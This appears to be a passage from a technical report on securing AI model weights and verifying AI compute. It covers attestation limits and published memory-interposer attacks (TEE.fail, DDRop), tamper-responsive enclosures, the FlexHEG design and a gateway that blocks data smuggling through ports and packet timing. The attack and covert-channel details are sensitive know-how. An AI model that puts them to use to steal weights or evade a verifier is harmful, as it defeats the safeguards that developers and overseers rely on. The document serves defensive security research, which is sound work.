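The supporting software is now an ordinary commercial product. In December 2026, the infrastructure company Spectro Cloud previewed a system for running AI agents on customers' own servers, including disconnected ones. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes how the system links to attestation from Fortanix, the security company whose key service NVIDIA also uses in its reference architecture. The system runs each agent in its own small virtual machine and keeps the real passwords and keys outside, so a misbehaving agent has none to steal.

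### What attestation cannot show

Approved software can still contain bugs, and the host is well placed to exploit them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the host controls all traffic to and from the protected environment, so it can answer the program's requests with malformed data to try to trigger a bug. Once an attacker can run code inside, the memory encryption no longer helps. Every extra library, open port or service in the image adds to the risk, so NVIDIA's short list of contents is sensible.

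The evidence also describes the machine only at the time the verifier asked for it, which may have been at launch several weeks earlier. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, includes rules on how often to repeat the check and how to treat reboots. Repeating the check will expose some later changes, but an attacker who alters data in memory without changing anything the chip measures could still pass.

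Some failures come from the system that checks the evidence. A key service that validates signatures incorrectly might give the key to a malicious image. If the service accepts a machine in debugging mode, the operator can read the weights from the program's memory. An attacker could also tamper with a chip or its firmware before delivery, so that the chip produces a genuine signature without protecting the weights.

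Pattern Labs and Anthropic relate these risks to the five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in 2024. The top two levels are for models that would be dangerous if stolen and that governments may try to steal. At those levels, RAND calls for a trusted execution environment that resists physical attacks, a key that is created inside it and never leaves, and auditors who examine the code. NVIDIA's reference architecture does not meet the first condition, and it meets the second only if the key service moves inside the environment. The architecture may be good enough for a model whose theft would mainly cost the developer money. A server in a hospital basement is a poor place to run a model that could help someone build weapons, even if the server passes attestation.

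### Which hardware supports the protection

The main processor and the accelerator must both support this protection. NVIDIA relies on AMD's and Intel's technologies for isolating virtual machines on the processor. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition as GPU options. GPUs older than the H100's generation lack full support, so a customer cannot simply add the protection to an old cluster.

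If an accelerator has no protection of its own, a developer can attach it to a protected environment on the main processor and try to block everyone else from accessing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure, because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone with a probe on the connection could read them.

Confidential computing software may support a chip without supporting a useful number of them together. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the B200 is limited to one GPU per confidential virtual machine, and its encryption keys cannot be rotated. The first general release of NVIDIA's version for containers, a common way to package software, supported single H100s and H200s, but several GPUs together only in a special H100 mode, according to its *Release Notes*.

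NVIDIA has tested its Fortanix implementation on a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000s, which have about 816 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters would fit at half a byte per parameter, with room left for the questions being processed, but not at one byte or more. Larger models need several servers, and the links between those servers need protection too. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left connections between accelerators out of their analysis, so their design principles do not show whether a model spread over many chips is safe.

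The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, lack parts the host needs for either AMD's or Intel's protection. NVIDIA lists this as a gap in production readiness and directs customers to special builds or newer versions. At a disconnected site, someone also has to store the GPUs' reference values in advance, because the verifier cannot fetch them from NVIDIA.

### Letting outsiders check the software

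Somebody has to examine the approved software to find out what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read its source code. Sharing the code need not expose the model, because the protected program only has to load and run whatever weights it receives, and should contain no secrets itself.

In the NVIDIA design, by contrast, the developer keeps control of its source code as well as its weights. A developer may reasonably want this because the software that makes a model run quickly can also be a trade secret. But the hospital then has to trust either the developer or an auditor.

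Reading a program's source code is not enough if someone else compiled it, because that person, or an intruder on their machine, could have added something during compilation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 conference talk about a vendor's tools for building protected programs. Developers downloaded the tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

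The best remedy is a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source code into the same file. The developer publishes the file, and the hospital or its auditor builds its own copy from the source and checks that the two files' fingerprints match. This only works if every stage is reproducible, including the packaging. If that is impractical, specialists can compare the compiled program with the source, but this takes longer and gives less certainty.

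Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, lets users benefit from such checks without doing any themselves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company records a measurement of every production release in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log. Apple also promises to publish the software images, offers a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac, and pays for important findings.

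The log makes it hard for Apple to run special software on one person's requests, because that software would have to appear in public. But it does not guarantee that anyone has examined a release before people use it. Apple can take up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the image, or less if an update comes out sooner, so a harmful version could run for weeks. The log therefore protects users mostly through deterrence, which suits a company with a reputation to lose. Researchers also get only part of the source code and must work out the rest from compiled programs.

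A software log doesn't show whether somebody has altered the server, so Apple checks the hardware separately. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data centre, several teams compare records from independent sources while an observer from outside Apple watches. A server gets the certificate that users' devices require only after these checks.

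In June 2026, the independent auditor's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concluded that Apple's controls over this process had been effective for the previous year. The audit did not cover physical security at three companies that house some of the servers, which is a significant omission for hardware in someone else's building. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year.

Apple has since moved part of the service into Google's data centres, so Apple owns the software and Google is the host. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that combines NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's own security chip. Apple keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the machines, which outsiders can check cryptographically for changes, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must rest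 on at least two *roots of trust* (the hardware and keys on which all later checks depend) from independent vendors, so one compromised manufacturer should not be enough to defeat the attestation.

Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software, because it does not want to rely on confidential computing alone to protect against side channels. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source version of that software together. NVIDIA's reference architecture has no such requirement and treats the host as untrusted. Apple's approach is more cautious, but it needs a host that is willing to open its systems. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that Apple planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

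A hospital could copy the iPhone's rule and refuse to send patients' records to any server whose measurement is missing from the developer's public log. This would protect the records more than the model's weights, because the developer already knows which software it approved and worries mainly about what the host might do to the machine.

### Replacing signature schemes that are built into chips

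All these checks assume that nobody can forge a chip's signature. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

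Current attestation reports from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use elliptic-curve signatures, which the post-quantum standards will eventually replace. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affect these signatures, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already listed a broken signature algorithm as a risk to confidential inference in 2025.

A stolen signing key compromises one chip, and the manufacturer can revoke that chip's certificate. An attacker with a practical way to forge the signatures would not need a chip. A program on an ordinary computer could pose as an approved server, present evidence that passes verification and receive the key to the weights. Revoking individual certificates would not help, because every chip that used the signature scheme would be equally easy to imitate.

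The developer can easily update the encrypted connection to the key service, the method for wrapping the key and the program that checks the signatures. The chip is harder to change because its identity usually depends on a secret from the factory, and the first code it runs, which checks the signature on everything loaded afterwards, is often permanent. A manufacturer may be able to change the attestation signature through new firmware. But if the permanent code accepts only a signature scheme that has been broken, an attacker could also sign false firmware, and the customer would need new chips. Anyone buying servers now for several years' use should therefore ask which signature schemes the permanent code supports.

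In the meantime, a developer could demand evidence that does not depend on the same mathematics. Apple's rule of two independent vendors protects against one dishonest or careless manufacturer, but a single mathematical attack could defeat both vendors' signatures if they are of the same kind. A key service would be slower but more robust if it stayed offline until an employee had confirmed the request by another route, or if it accepted requests only over a dedicated cable from a machine the developer had inspected.

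Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can copy encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. The host in a customer's building can also record the exchange that delivers the key. If someone later breaks the method that protected the exchange, the host can recover the key and decrypt its old copy of the weights, even if the developer has since changed the key. A developer should therefore move key delivery to a post-quantum method before it ships the model. It should do so even if the chips' signatures have to wait for the next generation of hardware, because recordings remain useful, while forged attestations work only as long as a key service responds to them.

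## Protecting hardware from the people who control the building

A host may not need to break any cryptography to steal a model, because it has physical access to the machine. The host's technicians can open the case, replace parts, cut the power at a chosen moment and attach probes to the *buses*, the wiring that carries data between chips. They can also buy identical servers to practise on, and the developer won't know how many they ruin before an attack works.

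On a server without confidential computing, a single probe on the connection to the GPU could be enough to capture a model's weights. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that an attacker there sees only raw bytes, with no labels to show which part of the model they belong to. But the software keeps weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which should help the attacker identify them. The main attacks that researchers have published since 2025 target the main processor's memory, rather than the GPU connection, on servers with confidential computing.

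### Physical attacks on protected memory

A trusted execution environment encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, which sit in sockets on the motherboard. Four attacks from the past 15 months use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an attack called Battering RAM for less than 50 euros and used it to extract secrets from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections. KU Leuven says the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University then used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 to defeat the attestation of SGX, Intel's older protection technology, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of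 server memory.

The TEE.fail attack, from October 2025, extended the problem to DDR5, the current generation of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the figure at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

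TEE.fail matters most for AI because an NVIDIA GPU's protection depends partly on the main processor's. With the stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran GPU workloads with no protection while still passing the checks. A developer's key service that relied on the same evidence would have released the decryption key for the model weights.

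The 2026 attack DDRop can both spy on what the processor reads and change it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report that the parts for its board cost $159, excluding labour and research, and that someone can install it in minutes. The board runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice.

Researchers used the DDRop attack on TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. They read a victim's memory and then restored the original data, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also made a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's optional stronger mode blocks the memory attack but not the false attestation, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attack had a more limited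 effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of parts | Memory | Protections affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's GPU protection through the stolen Intel key |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

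The attacks are somewhat harder than their low prices suggest, since the researchers are specialists who spent a long time developing them. But the DDRop team has published its board designs and code, so the next attacker will need less skill.

The makers do not regard any of this as a failure of their products. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave much the same answer to DDRop. That position is reasonable for a cloud company's own data centre, where the operator guards the building, but it leaves developers unprotected against an operator they do not trust.

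A fix would probably need new processors. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that an update cannot change the part of the chip that encrypts memory. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some of the protection to raise that limit to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not currently realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to drop SGX after its next server processors, but not for security reasons. Intel will concentrate on TDX, which DDRop also breaks.

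Some users of the technology have started to check where a processor is, which ordinary attestation does not show. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the machine is in a trusted cloud company's building, or giving secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests of seven ways to tie attestation evidence to a network connection. None of them stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

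A list of approved processors protects the developer against keys stolen elsewhere, but not if the hospital attacks its own server, because that server is on the list.

A host can sometimes attack the hardware without opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys.

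### Seals, cameras, cages, enclosures and guards

Owners can make physical access harder, or at least make it leave evidence. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a case or a door since the last inspection. Seals are cheap, and most of the expense is sending someone to inspect them. They do nothing during an intrusion, and a skilled attacker may be able to remove and replace one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention that people apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

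A host that tampers with many machines is likely to be caught unless its technique is nearly perfect. Suppose a host can open and reseal a machine and the inspector will miss it 99% of the time. If the host does this to 1,000 machines and the inspector checks them all, the chance of missing every one is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. However, a host that has practised on copies until it succeeds 99.99% of the time has a 90% chance of avoiding detection on all 1,000. Inspectors therefore benefit from changing their seals or methods in ways the host cannot rehearse.

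Repairs cause more trouble for seals than forgery does. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. If even a quarter of all the interruptions had required someone to open a case, staff would have broken about two seals a day for legitimate reasons. Each repair would then need a witness, because staff could otherwise use it to hide tampering.

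A camera can record who approached the machine and when, even if the seal looks intact afterwards. Data centres already have cameras, so the additional cost is mainly in protecting and reviewing the footage. But the host controls the lights, the power and usually the recordings. Aarne suggests tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, together with door controls that outsiders can verify, though there are no standards for such systems yet. Small parts are also hard to tell apart on camera, so a technician replacing a memory module looks much the same as one adding an interposer.

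A locked cage keeps out anyone without a key, and a forced lock is usually visible. A cage costs little to build but slows down repairs, because a developer that keeps the only key has to send somebody whenever a power supply fails. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks that cages and cameras help deter a rogue employee in normal cases but that a state could extract cryptographic keys from memory relatively easily. A cage in the hospital would help against contractors and junior staff, but the hospital's management could hire a locksmith to open it and replace the lock afterwards.

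*Tamper-responsive enclosures* respond to tampering automatically, without an inspector. In a typical design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls of the box, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. If someone drills or cuts into the mesh, the measurement changes and the device erases its keys. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps these defenses running if the host cuts the power.

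Banks and governments have used small devices of this kind for decades to hold cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although somebody broke an older IBM model. The makers reveal little about how the protections work, so it is hard to judge how well they would resist an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get into the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

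Heat is the main obstacle to putting an AI server in such a box. One NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so either air or liquid has to pass through the protected boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or keeping a sealed liquid loop inside that transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall. False alarms are another problem. If a sensor registers a knock from a trolley as drilling, it can put an expensive server out of action.

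Another approach, a *physically unclonable function*, needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny variations in a piece of hardware, which could be the mesh itself. Cutting the mesh would then change those variations and destroy the key. But generating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may need active sensors anyway.

Cheaper security chips are no substitute. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked the components that limit guesses at a PC's disk-encryption PIN, cutting the time needed to guess a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days. It also reports that owners of some machines can fix the flaw only by replacing a chip. An auditor who built a recorder from an ordinary PC and relied on its disk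 encryption would face the same risk.

Unlike these devices, guards can stop a person before they reach the machine. They are expensive, since staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and illness. Their usefulness also depends on who pays them. A hospital's own guards add little protection against the hospital, but guards at a third party's data centre can keep the hospital's staff away from the server. A state can order foreign guards out of its buildings, though their removal would at least alert the other side.

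### The FlexHEG design

The most ambitious proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), combines an enclosure with a chip that checks what the AI chip is doing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

A FlexHEG device contains an AI chip, all its memory and a small *guarantee processor*. In the strongest version, all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can therefore record them and sign statements about the chip's work. A developer might use a signed statement to show that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Many devices can combine their records to cover a training run that uses thousands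 of chips.

Ordinary attestation has a weakness: it covers only one virtual machine at a time. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start another virtual machine beside the approved one and run something else in it. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 1% of the capacity could perform 10^24 operations in less than four months. A guarantee processor on the chip's only data path would address this weakness because traffic from both virtual machines would pass through it.

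The memory belongs inside the enclosure for two reasons. It leaves no exposed socket for an interposer, and it saves a great deal of encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting a connection as

share of the chip's capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15),

where 75 is the approximate number of operations needed for each byte and the last figure is what an NVIDIA H100 can do in a second. An H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes a second with its own memory, so encrypting that traffic would take about 11% of its capacity. The fast links to neighbouring GPUs would take about 3%, and the slower connection towards the wider network about 0.5%. Dedicated encryption hardware would reduce the burden on the chip, but it would still use power and space.

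If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims. A chip that has lost this key can still calculate, but nobody should trust any claims it produces afterward. Erasing the key is enough if the parties only want to verify past work. If they want to enforce rules about future work, the device also has to disable the AI chip before the intruder can remove the guarantee processor. Otherwise a state could leave the agreement, cut open the boxes and keep using the chips.

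Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable the chip. Charged capacitors could apply a destructive voltage to it, and engineers could add these to existing products. Manufacturers could instead build in thousands of microscopic fuses that, once triggered, make the chip permanently useless. This would be harder to defeat, but it requires a new chip design. The most experimental idea is a reactive coating that burns out critical components.

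A state would be reluctant to fill its data centres with chips that can destroy themselves. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the design includes an option to block any chip that has not installed an approved update for, say, three months. Whoever approves the updates could then stop the chips by not approving any. Requiring several states to sign each update makes it harder for one rival to push through a harmful one, but it may let a few of them together withhold a necessary one.

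An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, and it requires less help from the manufacturer. But one break-in exposes every chip in the rack, and one failed part may force somebody to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips and leaving the failed ones in place. This is easier where all the chips connect through central switches than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

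### How far the prototypes have got

The published prototypes cover only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail. This can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but the prototype does not control what enters or leaves the chip. Another research group has built an enclosure that senses intrusions by radio, but reported testing it only with metal probes. The start-up TamperSec is working on tamper-responsive enclosures for AI hardware. Its customers should see an independent team try to defeat one, with several copies to practise on, before they trust it with valuable model weights.

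Petrie and Aarne hoped in April 2025 to have FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. A year later, Ansari still placed the on-chip metering that FlexHEG would provide in the category that needs research and development, and cited the lack of working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne's own estimates also make 2027 look too early for the full design:

| Task | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers | 2–10 person-years; usable within 1–3 years |
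| Design an open guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years |
| Build a complete version outside the chip companies | $10 million–$100 million; 2–4 years to deploy if it fits existing hardware easily |
| Build it into new AI chips and wait for them to replace the old ones | 3.7–7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work |

The quickest option would be to replace the network card that connects each server to the rest of the data centre. Existing cards already encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, and Amazon makes its own. The new card could monitor traffic between servers without the chip designer's help, but it would reveal less about what happens inside each server.

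AI companies would also have to accept the cost. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the tolerable increase is 1–2% of a data centre's cost in normal circumstances, 5% if regulators insist and 20% with strong political support.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

An enclosure protects a chip from people outside it, but it does nothing about a weakness that the designer or the factory put in the chip. It also makes such a weakness harder for the host to find.

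Sceptics argue first that a deliberate flaw can easily pass for a mistake. A modern processor has billions of transistors and a lot of secret built-in software, and researchers keep finding serious flaws that nobody appears to have planted. If an accidental flaw can let software extract an AMD processor's root secret, a state could plant a similar one and deny it. Petrie and Aarne worry that states taking part in the design might also do this to the enclosure, by choosing a material or layout vulnerable to one particular attack. Some changes made in the factory would be hard to see even under a microscope, because altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors leaves the wiring looking the same.

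A simpler way to cheat is to misuse the process that certifies chips. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys inside their own chips, and Gloria Z notes that anyone who controls this process could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, on a chip that does not exist. All three companies are American, so a rival of the United States would have good reason to reject the evidence even if every chip were perfect. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for AI governance.

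FlexHEG's supporters ask rivals to trust a guarantee processor rather than a whole AI chip. This processor can be much smaller and simpler, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing how the AI chip works. Experts from each side could then review the plans and question anything that seemed to have no good purpose. Open designs for security chips already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and Gloria Z notes that manufacturers have used some open designs in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

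Published plans show only what the factory was supposed to make, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing them with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and colleagues would also have specialists take samples apart. Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The factory cannot know exactly where the important functions will go, which makes many hidden changes impractical. The parties could also install three processors from different manufacturers and act only on results that at least two of them agree on. This would expose one dishonest supplier, provided that the other two were not working for the same state.

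These measures make a small processor's reports fairly believable, but it is unclear how much the processor can learn without relying on the large AI chip next to it. It can observe network traffic directly if the traffic has to pass through it. But a guarantee processor on a network card can only check the AI chip's memory by sending a request through that chip or its supporting hardware, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake the answer. They propose recomputing random samples of the work, which would force a cheater to keep a false account consistent across many operations. Nobody yet knows how hard that would be for a state that had designed the AI chip.

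Rivals could probably trust a simple, open device that monitors cables sooner than one that reports on the inside of an AI chip. Some designs for recording traffic avoid using any chip that both sides must trust.

### Choosing for a hospital and for a rival state

Suppose first that the host is the hospital from the earlier example and that a stolen model would only cost the developer money. The hospital itself has little reason to steal the model, because it would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its supplier, and several employees would have to keep the secret. The more likely thief is one technician or contractor who hopes to sell a copy.

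TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as access to its motherboard. The hospital should therefore make sure that nobody has both. The people who administer the server should not be able to open its cage, and the people who repair it should not have administrator passwords. This costs almost nothing and blocks the simplest version of the attack. The developer could add these protections:

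- a sealed case with a switch that erases the keys and shuts the server down when someone opens it
- a key service that accepts only this server's processors, so that a key stolen elsewhere is useless
- a camera on the cage that sends a copy of its footage to the developer
- two people at every repair, and a new seal afterwards

A case switch is much weaker than a full tamper-responsive enclosure, and someone with a spare server could learn to bypass it. The switch may be acceptable for a model that a competitor will overtake within a year. For a more valuable model, the developer should insist on a guarded data centre that belongs to neither party, with a private connection to the hospital. If the hospital will not let its records leave the building, the developer should provide a less valuable model.

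Suppose the host is a rival state and the device is an auditor's recorder. The state can assign hundreds of specialists to defeating it and may have had access to the building for years. The auditor should assume that the state could open any single recorder and extract whatever is inside, including the key that signs its reports. A valid signature would therefore be very weak evidence that a report came from the recorder.

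The best choice is therefore a recorder that contains nothing worth stealing and whose reports the verifier can check in other ways. The verifier should use tamper-evident cases and seals, watch them with its own cameras, and keep inspectors on site if the host allows it. It could also remove randomly chosen devices for examination. A self-destruct mechanism would add little to such a recorder, and setting it off by accident would leave a gap in the records.

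Enclosures are more useful when a state would have to break thousands of them. Stealing a model may take only one successful break-in, whereas Petrie and Aarne note that getting round a licence on computing could mean modifying thousands or millions of chips. An enclosure that a skilled team can open in a day is worthless against the theft, but opening 100,000 of them would take 100 such teams almost three years. FlexHEG could therefore eventually support limits on large training runs, even if the state opened a few boxes. But no enclosure now on sale is secure enough to justify putting a developer's most dangerous model in a rival's building.

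## Recording the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre

If a rival state can open any recorder in its own building, the verifier needs a reason to believe the recorder's reports beyond the signature of the chip inside. The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets each side check the other's processors through split optical fibres. The device's small processors sit at the edge of the data centre, where they fingerprint the traffic and clean it. Without the cleaning, a host could hide information in the control numbers attached to a message or in the moment it leaves the building, and the fingerprints would not show it.

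### One packet's route through the device

A customer's question to a chatbot travels as one or more *packets*, which are small blocks of data. Each packet has a *payload*, here text from the question, and *headers*, the addresses and control numbers that networks use to deliver it. The packets reach the data centre encrypted, and the host's own gateway decrypts them. The host would gain little by rigging the gateway, because it is on the outer side of the recorder and any result from the AI chips passes the recorder before reaching it.

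The readable packet then enters the *active warden*, the component that rewrites headers. One header field is the port number, which the sender's computer can choose fairly freely. An accomplice who used port 5000 for a zero and port 5001 for a one would send one hidden bit with every connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. A server inside the data centre that opens its own connections can typically choose from about 28,000 ports, enough to hide almost 15 bits in each connection.

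The warden replaces the port with a random number and keeps a table so that the reply still reaches the right program. It also randomises the number from which a connection starts counting its data, and then has to correct the count in every later packet. A fixed value would be simpler, but an outsider who can predict the starting number may be able to hijack the connection. Filler bytes carry no such risk, so the warden sets them to zero.

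The warden holds each cleaned packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information the host could send by varying the gaps between packets. A chatbot's user would hardly notice the delay from a 10-millisecond buffer.

The payload goes on to the server that runs the model, and the verifier's *hash processor* computes a fingerprint of the payload. A fingerprint can cover one packet or a group. It leaves out the packet headers because operators rarely keep them, and the host could not later reproduce a fingerprint that depended on them. Only the fingerprint travels to the verifier, over a separate fibre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that the last digits of a precise time could hide information, so the fingerprint carries no timestamp. Each side instead records when the fingerprint arrives. The model's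 answer leaves through the same components in the opposite direction.

The parties must agree how much data each fingerprint covers. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. If every token had its own fingerprint, the verifier could fingerprint all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and read the answer by looking for matches. Longer sequences are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume a machine that makes 200 trillion guesses a second, the speed of specialised Bitcoin hardware. In a month it could try about 5 × 10^20 sequences, enough for every possible sequence of three tokens. Real text is more predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the machine could try every plausible sequence of six.

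The host can prevent this by sending at least 10 tokens at a time, or the parties can agree on one fingerprint for every 100 packets. Using one fingerprint for a much larger group of packets would save storage but slow down checking. With one fingerprint a month, for example, the host would have to reproduce a month of traffic to answer a single challenge.

Some data centres also encrypt traffic internally. The device can fingerprint the encrypted data if the host keeps the keys for later checks, but this does not work if the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests leaving the recorded links unencrypted or having the recorder decrypt the traffic, which would be more complicated. Either way, a developer that relies on such an environment to protect its model from the host would lose some of that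 protection.

### How each side checks the other's processors

The verifier's hash processor reads the host's traffic in unencrypted form, so the host needs to know that the processor sends out only fingerprints. A passive optical splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of the output, which the host compares with fingerprints it computes from its own copy of the traffic. The simplest splitters are two glass fibres fused together, and inspectors from both sides can examine the join under a microscope. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps the host from interfering with the verifier's branch.

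Correct fingerprints could still carry a message in their timing or in some property of the light that the host's receiver does not measure. To prevent this, the host adds a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, releasing the fingerprints at times the hash processor cannot control. But the host could use the relay to alter the fingerprints, so a splitter after the relay sends a copy back to the hash processor, which checks that they are unchanged.

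Both sides also use splitters to check that the warden wrote the agreed numbers into the headers. The host can compare the traffic before and after it passes through the warden, which would show whether the warden had edited customers' questions or the model's answers.

Whoever chose the warden's random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides produce them together through a *coin-flip protocol*:

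1. Each side's device picks a long list of random numbers and sends the other a hash commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their lists, and each checks the other's list against the commitment.
3. They combine the lists bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

If the host's list begins 0110 and the verifier's begins 1011, the result begins 1101. The host cannot control the result, because it has to commit to its own list before seeing the verifier's. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its numbers at random. The devices do this in bulk before any packets arrive, so it adds no delay. The warden must use the numbers strictly in order, because otherwise it could choose numbers that encode a message.

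Whichever side reveals its list last can work out the result first, and it could fake a breakdown whenever it disliked the numbers. Each fake breakdown would give it a little influence. *A system overview* proposes an agreed limit on similar faults elsewhere in the system, with an investigation if either side exceeds it. The same rule would probably be enough here.

It is less clear what should happen when the two sides' processors disagree. A splitter can reveal a mismatch, but it can't show whether cheating or a faulty part caused it. The verifier's processor also has to raise the alarm from inside the host's building, and the system overview lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem.

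### How much a dishonest host could still smuggle out

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining leaks for a site that runs language models for customers. For their largest estimate, they assume 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and a host that controls every answer. The last column of the table below shows how long the host would need to send out one terabyte, the size of a large model.

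| Hidden route | Main assumptions | Estimated leak | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets released in each 10-millisecond window | One 100-gigabit link; packets of 200 bytes; no countermeasure | 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kilobits a second | About 130 years |
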